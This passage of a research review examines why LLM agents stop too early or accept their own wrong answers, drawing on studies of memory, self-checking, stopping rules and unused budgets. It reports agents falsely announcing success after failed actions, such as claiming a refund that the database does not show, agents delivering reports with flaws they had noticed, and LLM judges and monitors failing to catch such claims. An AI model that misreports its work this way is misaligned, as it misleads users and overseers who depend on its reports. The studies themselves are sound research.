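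In two examples, strategies stored in memory shortened one run and corrected a premature stop in the other. In the first, the agent had to buy a highly rated pair of men's shoes. Without memory, it struggled to find the right filter and took 29 turns; with memory, it took 10. In the second, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With memory, it opened the full order history and found the earliest.

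Using more stored experience can lower the success rate. On the shopping tasks, the rate was 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with strategies from one past task, and 44.4% with strategies from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the additional strategies were conflicting or irrelevant.

These runs were limited to 30 turns on WebArena, and most were far shorter. In AgentEHR, ReasoningBank runs with weaker models often used all 100 turns. The same kind of memory can therefore be associated with shorter runs on one set of tasks and very long runs on another.

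### When a shorter run is safe

Stored experience is most clearly useful when the same kind of task recurs. GenericAgent is a general-purpose agent that works with a browser, a terminal and files. After a task, it condenses what worked into a written procedure, keeping only what the results of its actions have confirmed. Its developers gave it nine research tasks of the same form on GitHub.

The first task took 32 model calls and seven and a half minutes. With a written procedure, the second took 12 calls and the third took 8. The agent later turned the procedure into code, and the last three tasks took 5 calls each, in under two minutes. Token use fell by about 90% between the first task and the last.

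The results for each round cover time, calls and tokens, but not the quality of the research, so they don't show whether the shorter runs were equally good. In a separate test on classifying dangerous goods, which did measure success, GenericAgent completed 13.87% of the tasks without a stored procedure, 52.44% with a full one, and 66.48% with a condensed version less than a third as long. A short set of instructions can therefore improve the work when the rules of a task are stable.

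The savings on GitHub are probably safe because much of the early effort went into working out how to do the task. Once the agent knows which pages to open and which commands to run, it only has to collect the facts for each new project. In the magazine example, a note to search each title and read the first sentence saves turns in the same way. A note that the first magazine is older would save even more turns, but it would lead to wrong answers about other magazines.

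Some of the work on a new patient is equally repeatable, because the hospital's tables keep the same layout and the agent always has to look up the official diagnosis names. If the agent in AgentEHR's showcase run had started with the table descriptions, it could have done the same clinical work in 12 turns instead of 20. A 12-turn run would have counted as a suspiciously early ending.

The patient's condition does not carry over in this way. Suppose a stored run diagnosed gallstones in someone with abdominal pain after checking two results. The next patient has the same pain and the same two results, but also has a tumour that only a scan report mentions. An agent that copies the stored run will finish before opening the report. ReflecTool can't easily prevent this by finding a better match, because it chooses examples based on the wording of the task, which may not mention what sets the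 patient apart.

A memory for clinical work could keep these two kinds of knowledge separate. It could store the layout of the records and the steps for looking up names, but require the agent to gather fresh evidence for each diagnosis. A lesson could also state when it applies. In the gallstone case, the agent might have to read any scan reports before using the shortcut.

### When learning narrows the search

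Experience can improve an agent's average performance while leading it to explore less. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian studied agents that search for new stable materials in a simulated research programme. Each agent worked for eight rounds on each of 30 chemical systems and wrote reflections on earlier rounds to use in later ones.

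Reflection considerably increased the number of new stable materials found per round, by 4.6 for the smaller model and 6.5 for the larger. Results also improved from one round to the next, which suggests that the agents were learning from their notes and not just getting lucky.

But the agents also tried a narrower range of chemical compositions, concentrating on families of materials close to those already known to be stable. This worked well in the systems Tan and colleagues tested. They warn that it could backfire where stable materials are rarer and more scattered, though they did not test such systems.

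The same could happen in diagnosis if an agent learned to check the most common diseases first. It would do well on most patients but miss more of the unusual cases. Turn counts alone might not reveal the change, because the agent could spend just as many turns on a smaller set of possibilities.

Training can strengthen this tendency in agents whose weights change. In *Escaping the Echo Trap*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and then revise its answer over three rounds of reflection. They began with GRPO, a common training method that samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each attempt gets a single reward for its whole sequence of answers.

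If the first revision corrects the answer and the next two repeat it, all three get the same credit, which rewards copying. Trying something new is riskier because it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model therefore learns to repeat itself even when its answer is wrong, which Du and colleagues call the Echo Trap. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.8% to 45.8% after one round of reflection, then fell back to 42.8% by the third. The changes between successive answers also shrank quickly.

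Their remedy, TRAE, gives each revision its own reward. During training, the model writes two alternative revisions at each round, which produces a branching tree of answers. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and a badly formatted one −1. For a revision in the first round, the reward is

r = s + 0.5m₁ + 0.25m₂

where s is its own score, m₁ is the average score of the two revisions that follow from it, and m₂ is the average score of the four after that. Suppose a first revision is wrong, but one of the next two is right and so are three of the last four. Its reward is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.4375. A wrong revision that leads only to more wrong answers gets 0. Training then compares each revision with others from the same round, so the model can learn to value a step that pays off later.

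With TRAE, average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 54.8% after one round of reflection and to 56.2% after two. Copying was therefore not inevitable, although even with TRAE the average stayed at 56.2% after the third round.

ReflecTool does not train its model, so it can't fall into the Echo Trap in exactly this way. But its storage rule also credits a whole run based on the final answer. An agent could adopt the idea behind TRAE by restarting a run at several points, comparing the results, and storing only the steps that helped. Du and colleagues tested their method mainly on mathematics and not on agents that use tools. For those agents, each restart would require new searches, and the method would have to credit a search that rules out a disease without changing the answer.

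## Why an agent accepts its own answer as finished

Agents with no stored experience also stop too early, so stored experience can't be the whole explanation. Another cause is that the same model usually writes the answer and judges whether it is good enough, using the same history for both.

Suppose the agent in the magazine example opens the page of a different magazine with the same name and reads the wrong founding date. If the harness then prompts it to check its answer, the model rereads its history, where that page still looks like the right one. It compares the same dates and gives the same answer. A user may take the repeated answer as confirmation, although the agent has gathered no new evidence.

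### Why a model misses its own errors

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting identical mistakes in two places. In one condition, the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply already says so, and the model continues writing from there. Tsui then compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

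blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75% (1 − 0.2/0.8). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves but did not use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the example conversations that such models learn from rarely contain self-corrections, while text from reasoning models contains many.

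Real errors were much harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

An agent can still accept its own wrong answer when it checks that answer in a fresh context. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a new context whether the proposed answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own.

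Hiding the first answer did not help much either. When the models solved the same questions again without seeing it, they repeated the original error, or made a compatible one, 79.0% of the time. In another test, each model revised its answer over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer in 66.9% to 96.0% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and ended up with a correct one in at most 5.9%.

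The evidence on reviewing text is more mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts for Claude Opus 4.6 to find. A single review in the original session scored an F1 of 27.1%. A second review in the same session did not help, scoring 21.7%. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, which was higher than the second review but not significantly different from the single one, so the advantage of a fresh session over one ordinary review remains unproven. Every method found fewer than 30% of the errors.

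Models seem to have more trouble finding errors in their own drafts than accepting corrections to them. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes a test in which four models received program-verified corrections to their own drafts. The models showed little or no sign of rejecting these corrections more often because they had written the drafts.

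### When an answer stops changing

Some systems treat an unchanged answer as finished. For example, ReflecTool's iterative refinement stops rewriting an action once two successive versions match. This can produce superficial convergence, in which the answer stops changing even though the agent never gathered the evidence needed to settle it.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, looked for this pattern in 144 sequences of self-criticism. Three older, inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. Each model revised its previous output over ten iterations. In half of the sequences, it received one outside check, such as a calculation or a verified fact, at the third iteration.

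DeVilling measured change with normalized edit distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the next and adjusts for length. When the models received no outside information, the average distance fell from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, a drop of 55%. The drop ranged from 36.8% for Gemini to 84.3% for Claude. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly, so the answers became more stable without becoming more correct.

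In the sequences with an outside check, the distance rose 28%, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after it. This shows that the new information changed the text, but DeVilling does not report that it made the answers more accurate.

A small study of three models is too little evidence for DeVilling's conclusion that the decline is a structural limit of self-correction. The models had instructions not to add new information except at the outside check, which alone could have reduced the changes. Many texts also kept changing, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's main definition of a plateau. Edit distance measures wording, so a model could fix an answer by changing one digit and barely affect the score.

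### A stopping rule that set the run length

A harness can make every run short even if the model has no tendency to stop early. In *GraphEvoResearcher*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to solve mathematics and logic problems by building a graph of claims, with links between claims that supported or contradicted each other. The limit was four steps, but all 150 runs in the main experiment stopped at step 2.

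The cause was a combination of the prompt and the stopping rule. The prompt led the model to state its conclusion in the first step, and the rule ended a run when

answer given and step ≥ 2.

The model had an answer at step 1, but the rule could not end the run until step 2. A chart of run lengths would show a single tall bar at 2, which someone could easily misread as evidence that the model was overconfident or that two steps were enough.

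Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the model to one new claim per step and eight steps per run. Runs then averaged between 2.64 and 3.28 steps, depending on the set of problems. When they changed the rule so that a run continued until a score for the graph's structure stopped changing, the averages rose to between 4.16 and 5.60. Runs under both rules used the same stored model responses, so random variation between runs did not affect the comparison. The longer runs got the same questions right and wrong as the shorter ones.

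The graph, meant to show when an answer needed more work, relied on the model to label its own contradictions. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the model changed its answer on six without labeling a contradiction, and it labeled contradictions on four others. A harness that reopened a run only after a labeled contradiction would not have reopened any of those six runs, two of which ended in wrong answers.

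### Settling early and stopping early

An agent can also settle on an interpretation long before it calls finish. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call this premature commitment if it prevents a useful revision. They looked for early settling in the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 HotpotQA questions and ran it ten times on each, with a limit of 25 turns. At a given turn, they compared the hidden states from every pair of runs on the same question:

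similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state in run i, and the cosine is 1 if two states point in the same direction. High similarity means the runs have reached similar internal states, which Mehta and Datta call representational commitment.

Questions with more similar hidden states at turn 4 had less variable run lengths (correlation −0.35). Variation here is the standard deviation of the number of turns divided by the mean, so two runs of 12 and 13 turns have a variation of 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, while runs of 5 and 25 turns have a variation of 10/15 = 0.67. The same relationship appeared in two other models, and it was stronger for Llama on another set of questions, StrategyQA (−0.83).

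Much of this probably reflects what the agents read. Runs that retrieve similar pages should have similar hidden states and similar lengths. The overlap in retrieved text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and the hidden states added no significant information beyond that overlap. The correlation was close to zero on the hard questions (−0.02), where early commitment could matter most.

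The measure also could not distinguish good commitments from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, which was not a significant difference. The first abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* described agents that spend the rest of a run defending their early reading, but the revised paper acknowledges that the experiments include no direct observation of an agent rejecting a correction.

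The method could still help decide where to put more effort. With three partial runs per question, a monitor could distinguish questions with stable behaviour from those with variable behaviour fairly well, but it did not predict which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.81, so it ranked a random question from each group in the correct order 81% of the time.

Mehta and Datta also tested a prompt telling the agent to commit to a strategy at turn 3. Run lengths varied 28% less than with an equally long neutral prompt, but accuracy was about the same (90.8% against 90.2%). The standard agent, with no added prompt, scored 92.3%.

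This work provides little evidence about runs that end very early, because the main analysis needed hidden states from turn 4. It excluded six hard questions whose runs ended too early to provide them. Accuracy on those six did not differ significantly from accuracy on the other hard questions, but six is too few to show that stopping early was harmless.

### Claiming success after a failure

Agents often finish by announcing success without checking whether their actions worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database shows no refund.

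Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. A program searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs for claims of success or admissions of failure. Its labels matched a human reader's on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

| Type of service | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% |
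| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

As a share of all runs, false successes made up about 10% in airline and retail together and 0.4% in telecom.

A likely reason for the difference is that the simulated telecom customers could check the state of the system for themselves. If an agent says that a phone is working again, the customer can test it and reply that it isn't, and the run continues. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, so the customer had to take its word.

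Advani presents this as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only area with this arrangement, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in other ways. Differences in how agents word their closing messages could also have affected the count.

More reasoning did not reliably prevent false success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate, at 79% of its failures, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked rather than check that it had.

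Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, where some agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Among failed runs with such a record, 75.8% claimed success. Run length was a poor warning sign of these false claims. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls to the apps on average, while those that admitted failure made 37. On hard tasks, agents averaged 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission. A monitor that flagged only short runs would miss many of the false claims on hard tasks.

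Advani tested five language models as judges of the customer-service runs, and none scored above 0.65 AUROC at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification barely helped. They tended to believe confident closing messages, and they could see only the transcript, not the database.

A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, so it is more useful for deciding which runs to inspect than for automatically rejecting an agent's answer.

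### Bad checks and early quitting in IT work

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, found similar problems in agents that investigate computer outages. They labelled 310 runs from ITBench, a set of IT tasks, using MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of failure based on more than 1,600 earlier runs. MAST separates premature termination, in which an agent gives up too soon, from incorrect verification, in which it wrongly concludes that it has succeeded, so an agent that checks its answer can still stop by mistake.

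Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models in the study. For Gemini-3-Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. The agent often found the right signals but stopped before confirming what they meant. It also repeated steps less in failed runs, which suggests it sometimes needed to keep investigating. Checking the same measurement twice can be useful when a system is still recovering, although Liao and colleagues counted several kinds of repetition as errors in AgentEHR.

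Kimi-K2 had trouble stopping at the right time. Among its failures, premature termination increased by 46% and not recognising when to stop increased by 43%. Some runs quit just before solving the problem, while others kept looping. A model that makes both mistakes could still have a normal average turn count.

The figures leave some uncertainty about how much these errors mattered. Sebin and colleagues do not say whether the increases are relative or in percentage points, and they list incorrect verification as both a fatal error and a recoverable one. In 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs, the agent also took actions that did not match its reasoning, so those runs might have failed even if the agent had stopped later.

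### Learning the wrong lesson from a failed run

A self-evolving agent has another chance to find its mistake when it reflects after the run. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,821 recorded runs from text games, simulated science experiments, shopping and travel planning. For each run, a model had to say whether the agent could have done better, find the turns where it went wrong, and explain the mistake.

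GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answered the first question correctly about 94% to 95% of the time. However, the researchers selected runs that contained failures, so a model that always said yes would also have scored well. In group travel planning, where the mistakes were subtler, the scores fell to 66.0% and 60.4%.

Explaining the failure was harder. Even when told which turns to examine, GPT-4.1 named the correct type of mistake only 55.8% of the time and Qwen3-32B only 45.1%. Each model got all three parts right in fewer than 30% of runs.

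These errors matter if the agent stores its explanation as a lesson. Huang and colleagues placed agents in situations where they could repeat an earlier mistake. For mistakes confined to a single turn, agents avoided the repeat 48.5% of the time if the model had fully understood the original failure, and 37.3% otherwise. Only recognising that something had gone wrong did not significantly help. These results are correlational, and some mistakes may have been easier both to explain and to avoid.

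The agent that copied the gallstone diagnosis missed a tumour. If it concludes that it used the wrong search term, it may store advice about search terms and stop just as early on the next patient.

### Checks that bring in new information

Self-checking can work much better when the model has new evidence to check its answer against. A coding agent can run a test, a research agent can open the original source, and a customer-service agent can look up a refund in the database.

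*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on long office and coding tasks, using the same model to produce and check the work. The model attempted each task ten times, then compared the claims in those attempts with the source files and data, without seeing the correct answers.

In one of their examples, two attempts give revenue as 100 million dollars, based on a draft, while a third gives 120 million, based on the final report. A check of the files' history shows that the final report replaced the draft. A separate check for errors shared by all the attempts shows that the currency should be euros. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

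Agreement was often misleading in the real runs too. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, and 34% of the values that all ten agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, the most common value was right only 47% of the time, although at least one attempt had the correct value in 74% of cases.

Checking and revising the work raised average scores by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. These gains required nine extra attempts as well as the checking. When Zhang and colleagues compared methods for choosing the best attempt, a model with the same files and tools but no checking procedure achieved only about half the improvement.

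The check must also be able to show that the answer is wrong. A test that always passes can't do this, and neither can a search that only returns the agent's answer in other words. In the medical-image study, Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. In an initial test, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

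An agent working through hospital records gets no new evidence from another call to `think`, though it might from opening an unread scan report. But no tool in AgentEHR can confirm that a list of diagnoses is complete. The agent can check each listed diagnosis against the record, but to find a missing one it has to search for conditions it has not yet considered.

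## Long tasks that agents leave with budget unused

An agent in AgentEHR cannot check how much its answer could still improve, but this is easier to measure in some longer tasks. For example, when an agent spends hours making a program faster, a verifier can score every version it submits, and researchers can compare a run that stopped with similar runs that kept going. Zheng and colleagues did this for two large sets of runs and found that agents often stop with much of their time left, when they could still improve their results.

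### How much time agents leave

The first set comes from AutoLab, as do the closing messages described in the first section. It has 36 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors (GPUs), with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted every task three times in the same harness, and 665 of the 756 runs had complete records. The second set comes from FrontierSWE, which has 34 software-engineering tasks with a limit of 20 hours. Its public records cover 1,517 runs by nine models, but most of the detailed results use only the 724 runs that show every score with its time. Scores on both go up to 100, and a run keeps its best score so far, so a failed experiment can't lower it.

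On AutoLab, the agent stopped by its own choice in 65.6% of runs, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the limit, after using a median of 53% of the budget. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but in 98.5% of these early endings the agent had submitted work in the last 5% of the run, which suggests that it had handed in its work and finished.

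Unused time is a loss only if the agent could have done something useful with it. To estimate how much more agents could have gained, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with other runs by the same model on the same task that were still going at that moment and had scores within five points. Suppose one run stops with a score of 70, while another has 68 at that moment and eventually reaches 74. The second run's six-point gain estimates how much the first could have gained by continuing. On average, the matched runs gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline.

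A run keeps its best score, so these gains could not have been negative, and finding them above zero means little. Their size is more informative, but it may overstate the benefit of continuing if the agents that continued had better ideas left to try. Zheng and colleagues partly addressed this on AutoLab by also matching runs on their recent gains and the time since their last improvement. The estimate rose to 8.4 points, though with a wide margin of error (1.8 to 13.8). Neither set of runs tests the effect directly by having the harness make a stopped agent continue.

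EdgeBench, a third set of long tasks, comes closer to that test because its harness refuses an agent's attempts to stop. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of the improvement between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. Those six hours are 60% of the period, so progress slowed but was still substantial. EdgeBench publishes only average curves, so readers can't check what happened after each refused stop.

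### What happens just before an agent stops

If agents judged well when to stop, they would tend to stop when they had little left to gain. Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, to within 2.5%. Because these runs share the same model ability, task difficulty and elapsed time, any pattern in which runs stop first must come from how each run has gone.

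Zheng and colleagues found that recent improvement did not predict stopping once they accounted for the time since the last submission. Without that adjustment, agents that had improved recently were more likely to stop. Each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement multiplied the odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. A score can improve only when the agent submits something, so a recent improvement also means a recent submission.

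Agents stopped soon after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score. The last submission before an agent stopped set a new best 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs.

Part of this pattern is expected, because an agent that has decided to finish will usually submit its work first. About a fifth of the AutoLab submissions contained wording typical of wrapping up. The agent stopped soon after 31.2% of these, compared with 4.6% of other submissions. The submission may therefore result from the decision to stop rather than cause it.

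More surprisingly, the current score did not predict stopping after controlling for the timing of submissions, even though the score is a good guide to how much a run can still gain. For example, two runs by GLM-5.2 on the same task had each gone about 10% of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7 more, while the run with 91 gained 1.0.

These runs differ in headroom, the gap between a run's best score and a reference score for the task. Over the next 10% of the budget, a run 10 points behind its matched runs gained 2.4 more points than they did on AutoLab and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. A long stretch without improvement made a new best less likely in the next step, clearly on FrontierSWE but only weakly on AutoLab. It did not make the next improvement smaller. Zheng and colleagues use these results to derive a stopping rule and to test when a harness should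 restart a run.

The reasons agents gave for stopping were slightly more informative than when they stopped. Most of those that stopped on AutoLab claimed to have completed the task, and 26.4% said they had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Another run of the same model later did better in 24% of these cases, compared with 46% for other claims of completion. A claim to have reached a limit is therefore more reliable than a simple claim of completion, but it is still wrong too often for a harness to rely on it.

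### How persistence and productivity combine in one score

Models differed greatly in how long they kept working. The table shows the AutoLab results. The second-to-last column gives the points a model gained after the first 5% of the budget, per full budget allowed. The last column gives the same gain per budget's worth of time the agent spent working.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median budget used | Gain per budget allowed (rank) | Gain per budget worked (rank) |
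|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last by the first measure and at the top by the second. The two measures are linked by a simple product:

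gain per budget allowed = share of the time worked × gain per budget worked

GPT-5.5's agents worked for about 27% of the available time, since 32.3 is about 0.27 × 118.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro's agents worked for about 80%, since 51.9 is about 0.80 × 64.7. DeepSeek worked at a little over half of GPT-5.5's pace but for about three times as long, and finished ahead. GPT-5.5 scored lower mainly because it worked for less time, which can't be seen from the final scores alone.

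The comparison favors models that stop early, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. At its measured pace, GPT-5.5 would have gained 118.6 points over a full budget, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. A fairer comparison covers the period between 5% and 20% of the budget, when nearly all the agents were still working. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gained the most per unit of working time in that period, and GPT-5.5 came third, so early gains alone do not explain the reversal.

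The same reasoning applies to a chart of average scores over time, which usually flattens towards the end. At any time t, the average rate of improvement across all runs is

S(t) × g(t)

where S(t) is the share of runs still working and g(t) is the average rate among them. Between an early period (10% to 35% of the budget) and a late one (60% to 100%), S fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The runs still working also slowed, with g dropping from 98.3 points per budget to 20.5, and the product of the two fell from 79.7 to 9.1. Because the factors multiply, taking logarithms separates their contributions, and the stopped runs account for this share of the fall:

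ln(0.81 / 0.44) / ln(79.7 / 9.1) ≈ 28%

The other 72% came from slower progress in the runs that continued. A flat curve can therefore look like a limit of the models' ability even when more than a quarter of the flattening comes from agents that have stopped. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside scores, how much of the budget agents used and whether the harness accepted their attempts to stop.

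### An agent told to run 180 experiments

*AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a case of early stopping that cannot be explained by an agent losing track of time, because the budget was a number of experiments. AgentGA builds prediction models for 16 past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. It launches short runs in successive generations, asks each run for three experiments, and lets later runs read the files of the best earlier ones. With three runs in each of up to 20 generations, the nominal budget is 180 experiments.

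For comparison, the researchers gave one agent the whole allowance in a single conversation, with no earlier runs to draw on. Its instructions matched a first-generation AgentGA agent's except for one line, which asked for 180 attempts instead of 3.

In 14 of the 16 competitions, this agent stopped before completing 90% of its allowed experiments, after a median of 22.5, or 12.5% of the allowance. It mentioned the allowance while planning in all 14 runs, and in 13 it noted in its final check that some was left. In 11, it gave convergence or noise as the reason for leaving experiments unused. In one run, it stopped after 29 experiments and called this "a justified early stop".

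The scores cast doubt on that justification. In 11 of the 14 runs, the agent found its best result in the last fifth of its experiments. If its scores had levelled off and varied only by chance, this would have happened in about three runs. AgentGA also went on to find a better solution in 11 of those 14 competitions, as measured on data held back during development.

Whether the agent should have continued also depends on the cost. AgentGA's solutions beat 71.1% of human teams on average, compared with 61.2% for the single agent's, but the difference is within the margin of error. AgentGA ran 4.7 times as many experiments and cost 20.7 times as much in model use. The single agent clearly stopped prematurely in the first sense, because it had not done what the instructions asked. The case for the second sense is weaker, because a user on a tight budget might have been happy with the result.

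### Research projects with money left over

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one in a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for GPU experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

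One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the other about 40%. Both could check their spending and the time at any moment, often did, and were encouraged to use what remained. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The more damaging decisions came much earlier. The first agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The second tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on tests too small to be conclusive. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but it spent them on a paper arguing that no method of the requested kind could work.

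These agents resemble the doctors in Newman-Toker's case, who kept ordering tests after they had stopped questioning their diagnosis. Both projects lasted days, so neither would look short in a chart of run lengths. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults.

A rerun of one project partly supports this view. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, made many of the same mistakes but had the opposite budget problem. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The harness in this rerun resumed the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so the spending does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have persisted by itself.

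### A research run that ended after four turns

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a much more abrupt ending. Fei, Liu and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and harness once on each of 100 tasks based on published research, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps. The instructions listed six stages of work, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the finished report.

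One run by Qwen3.7-Max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent stated a hypothesis, rejected an alternative, and described what evidence would disprove the hypothesis. It then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction, although there was no user to give one. It scored zero because it had run no experiment and delivered no result.

Fei and colleagues classify this run as "premature termination". They found this fault in 129 of the 800 runs (16.1%) and, less clearly, in 108 more. The rate ranged from 6 in 100 runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44 in 100 for GPT-5-mini. They define the fault as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, which covers much more than stopping at a hypothesis. They do not report how many runs ended as early as the four-turn one, so 16.1% is not an estimate of how common such endings are.

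GPT-5-mini was the only model that ran in Codex, so its high rate may partly reflect the harness. Among the six models that ran in Claude Code, the rate ranged from 6% to 23%. An AI judge assigned the labels, and Fei and colleagues consider this type of label less reliable than labels based on a concrete mismatch between files.

Some other runs ended because the agent expected the conversation to continue. One agent started its forecasting models in the background, promised to check the results, and asked the user what to focus on next. Another scheduled a wake-up call for itself, but the session closed first, which also ended the training it was waiting for. These agents stopped because they misunderstood the setting, not because they thought their work was finished. The few AutoLab agents that waited for approval from an absent user made a similar mistake.

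Far more often, in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work but delivered the report without correcting it. For example, one agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. In its review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have been easy, but the agent left the claim in the abstract and finished. Better self-criticism would not have prevented this stop, because the agent had already identified the problem.

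### Possible causes

Only AgentGA's full system revises itself between runs in these studies, so self-evolution need not be the cause of the other agents' early stops. In the AgentGA study, the agent that stopped far short of its budget was the single agent, which had no earlier runs to learn from.

Tan and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Models learn from long tasks, but rarely from tasks with hundreds of experiments, so they may conclude too early that they are done. In the AgentGA study, 98.2% of the agents that were asked for three new experiments delivered at least three, which fits this explanation. But those agents also worked in shorter, fresh conversations, so conversation length might matter as much as the size of the request.

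Tan and colleagues say they have not tested their explanation. A first step would be to ask the same model for 3, 10, 30, 100 and 180 experiments in separate runs. If it stopped at about 20 whenever the request was larger, that would suggest a habitual run length. To show that training caused the habit, researchers would also need to train copies of one model on tasks of different lengths.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest instead that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in a few hours. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it learned from text written by people who can't work that fast. According to Zheng and colleagues, AgentTime (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) shows that agents misjudge their own running time, and BAGEN (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they keep using their budget on tasks that are bound to fail. Poor judgement about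 budgets can evidently make agents continue too long as well as stop too early.

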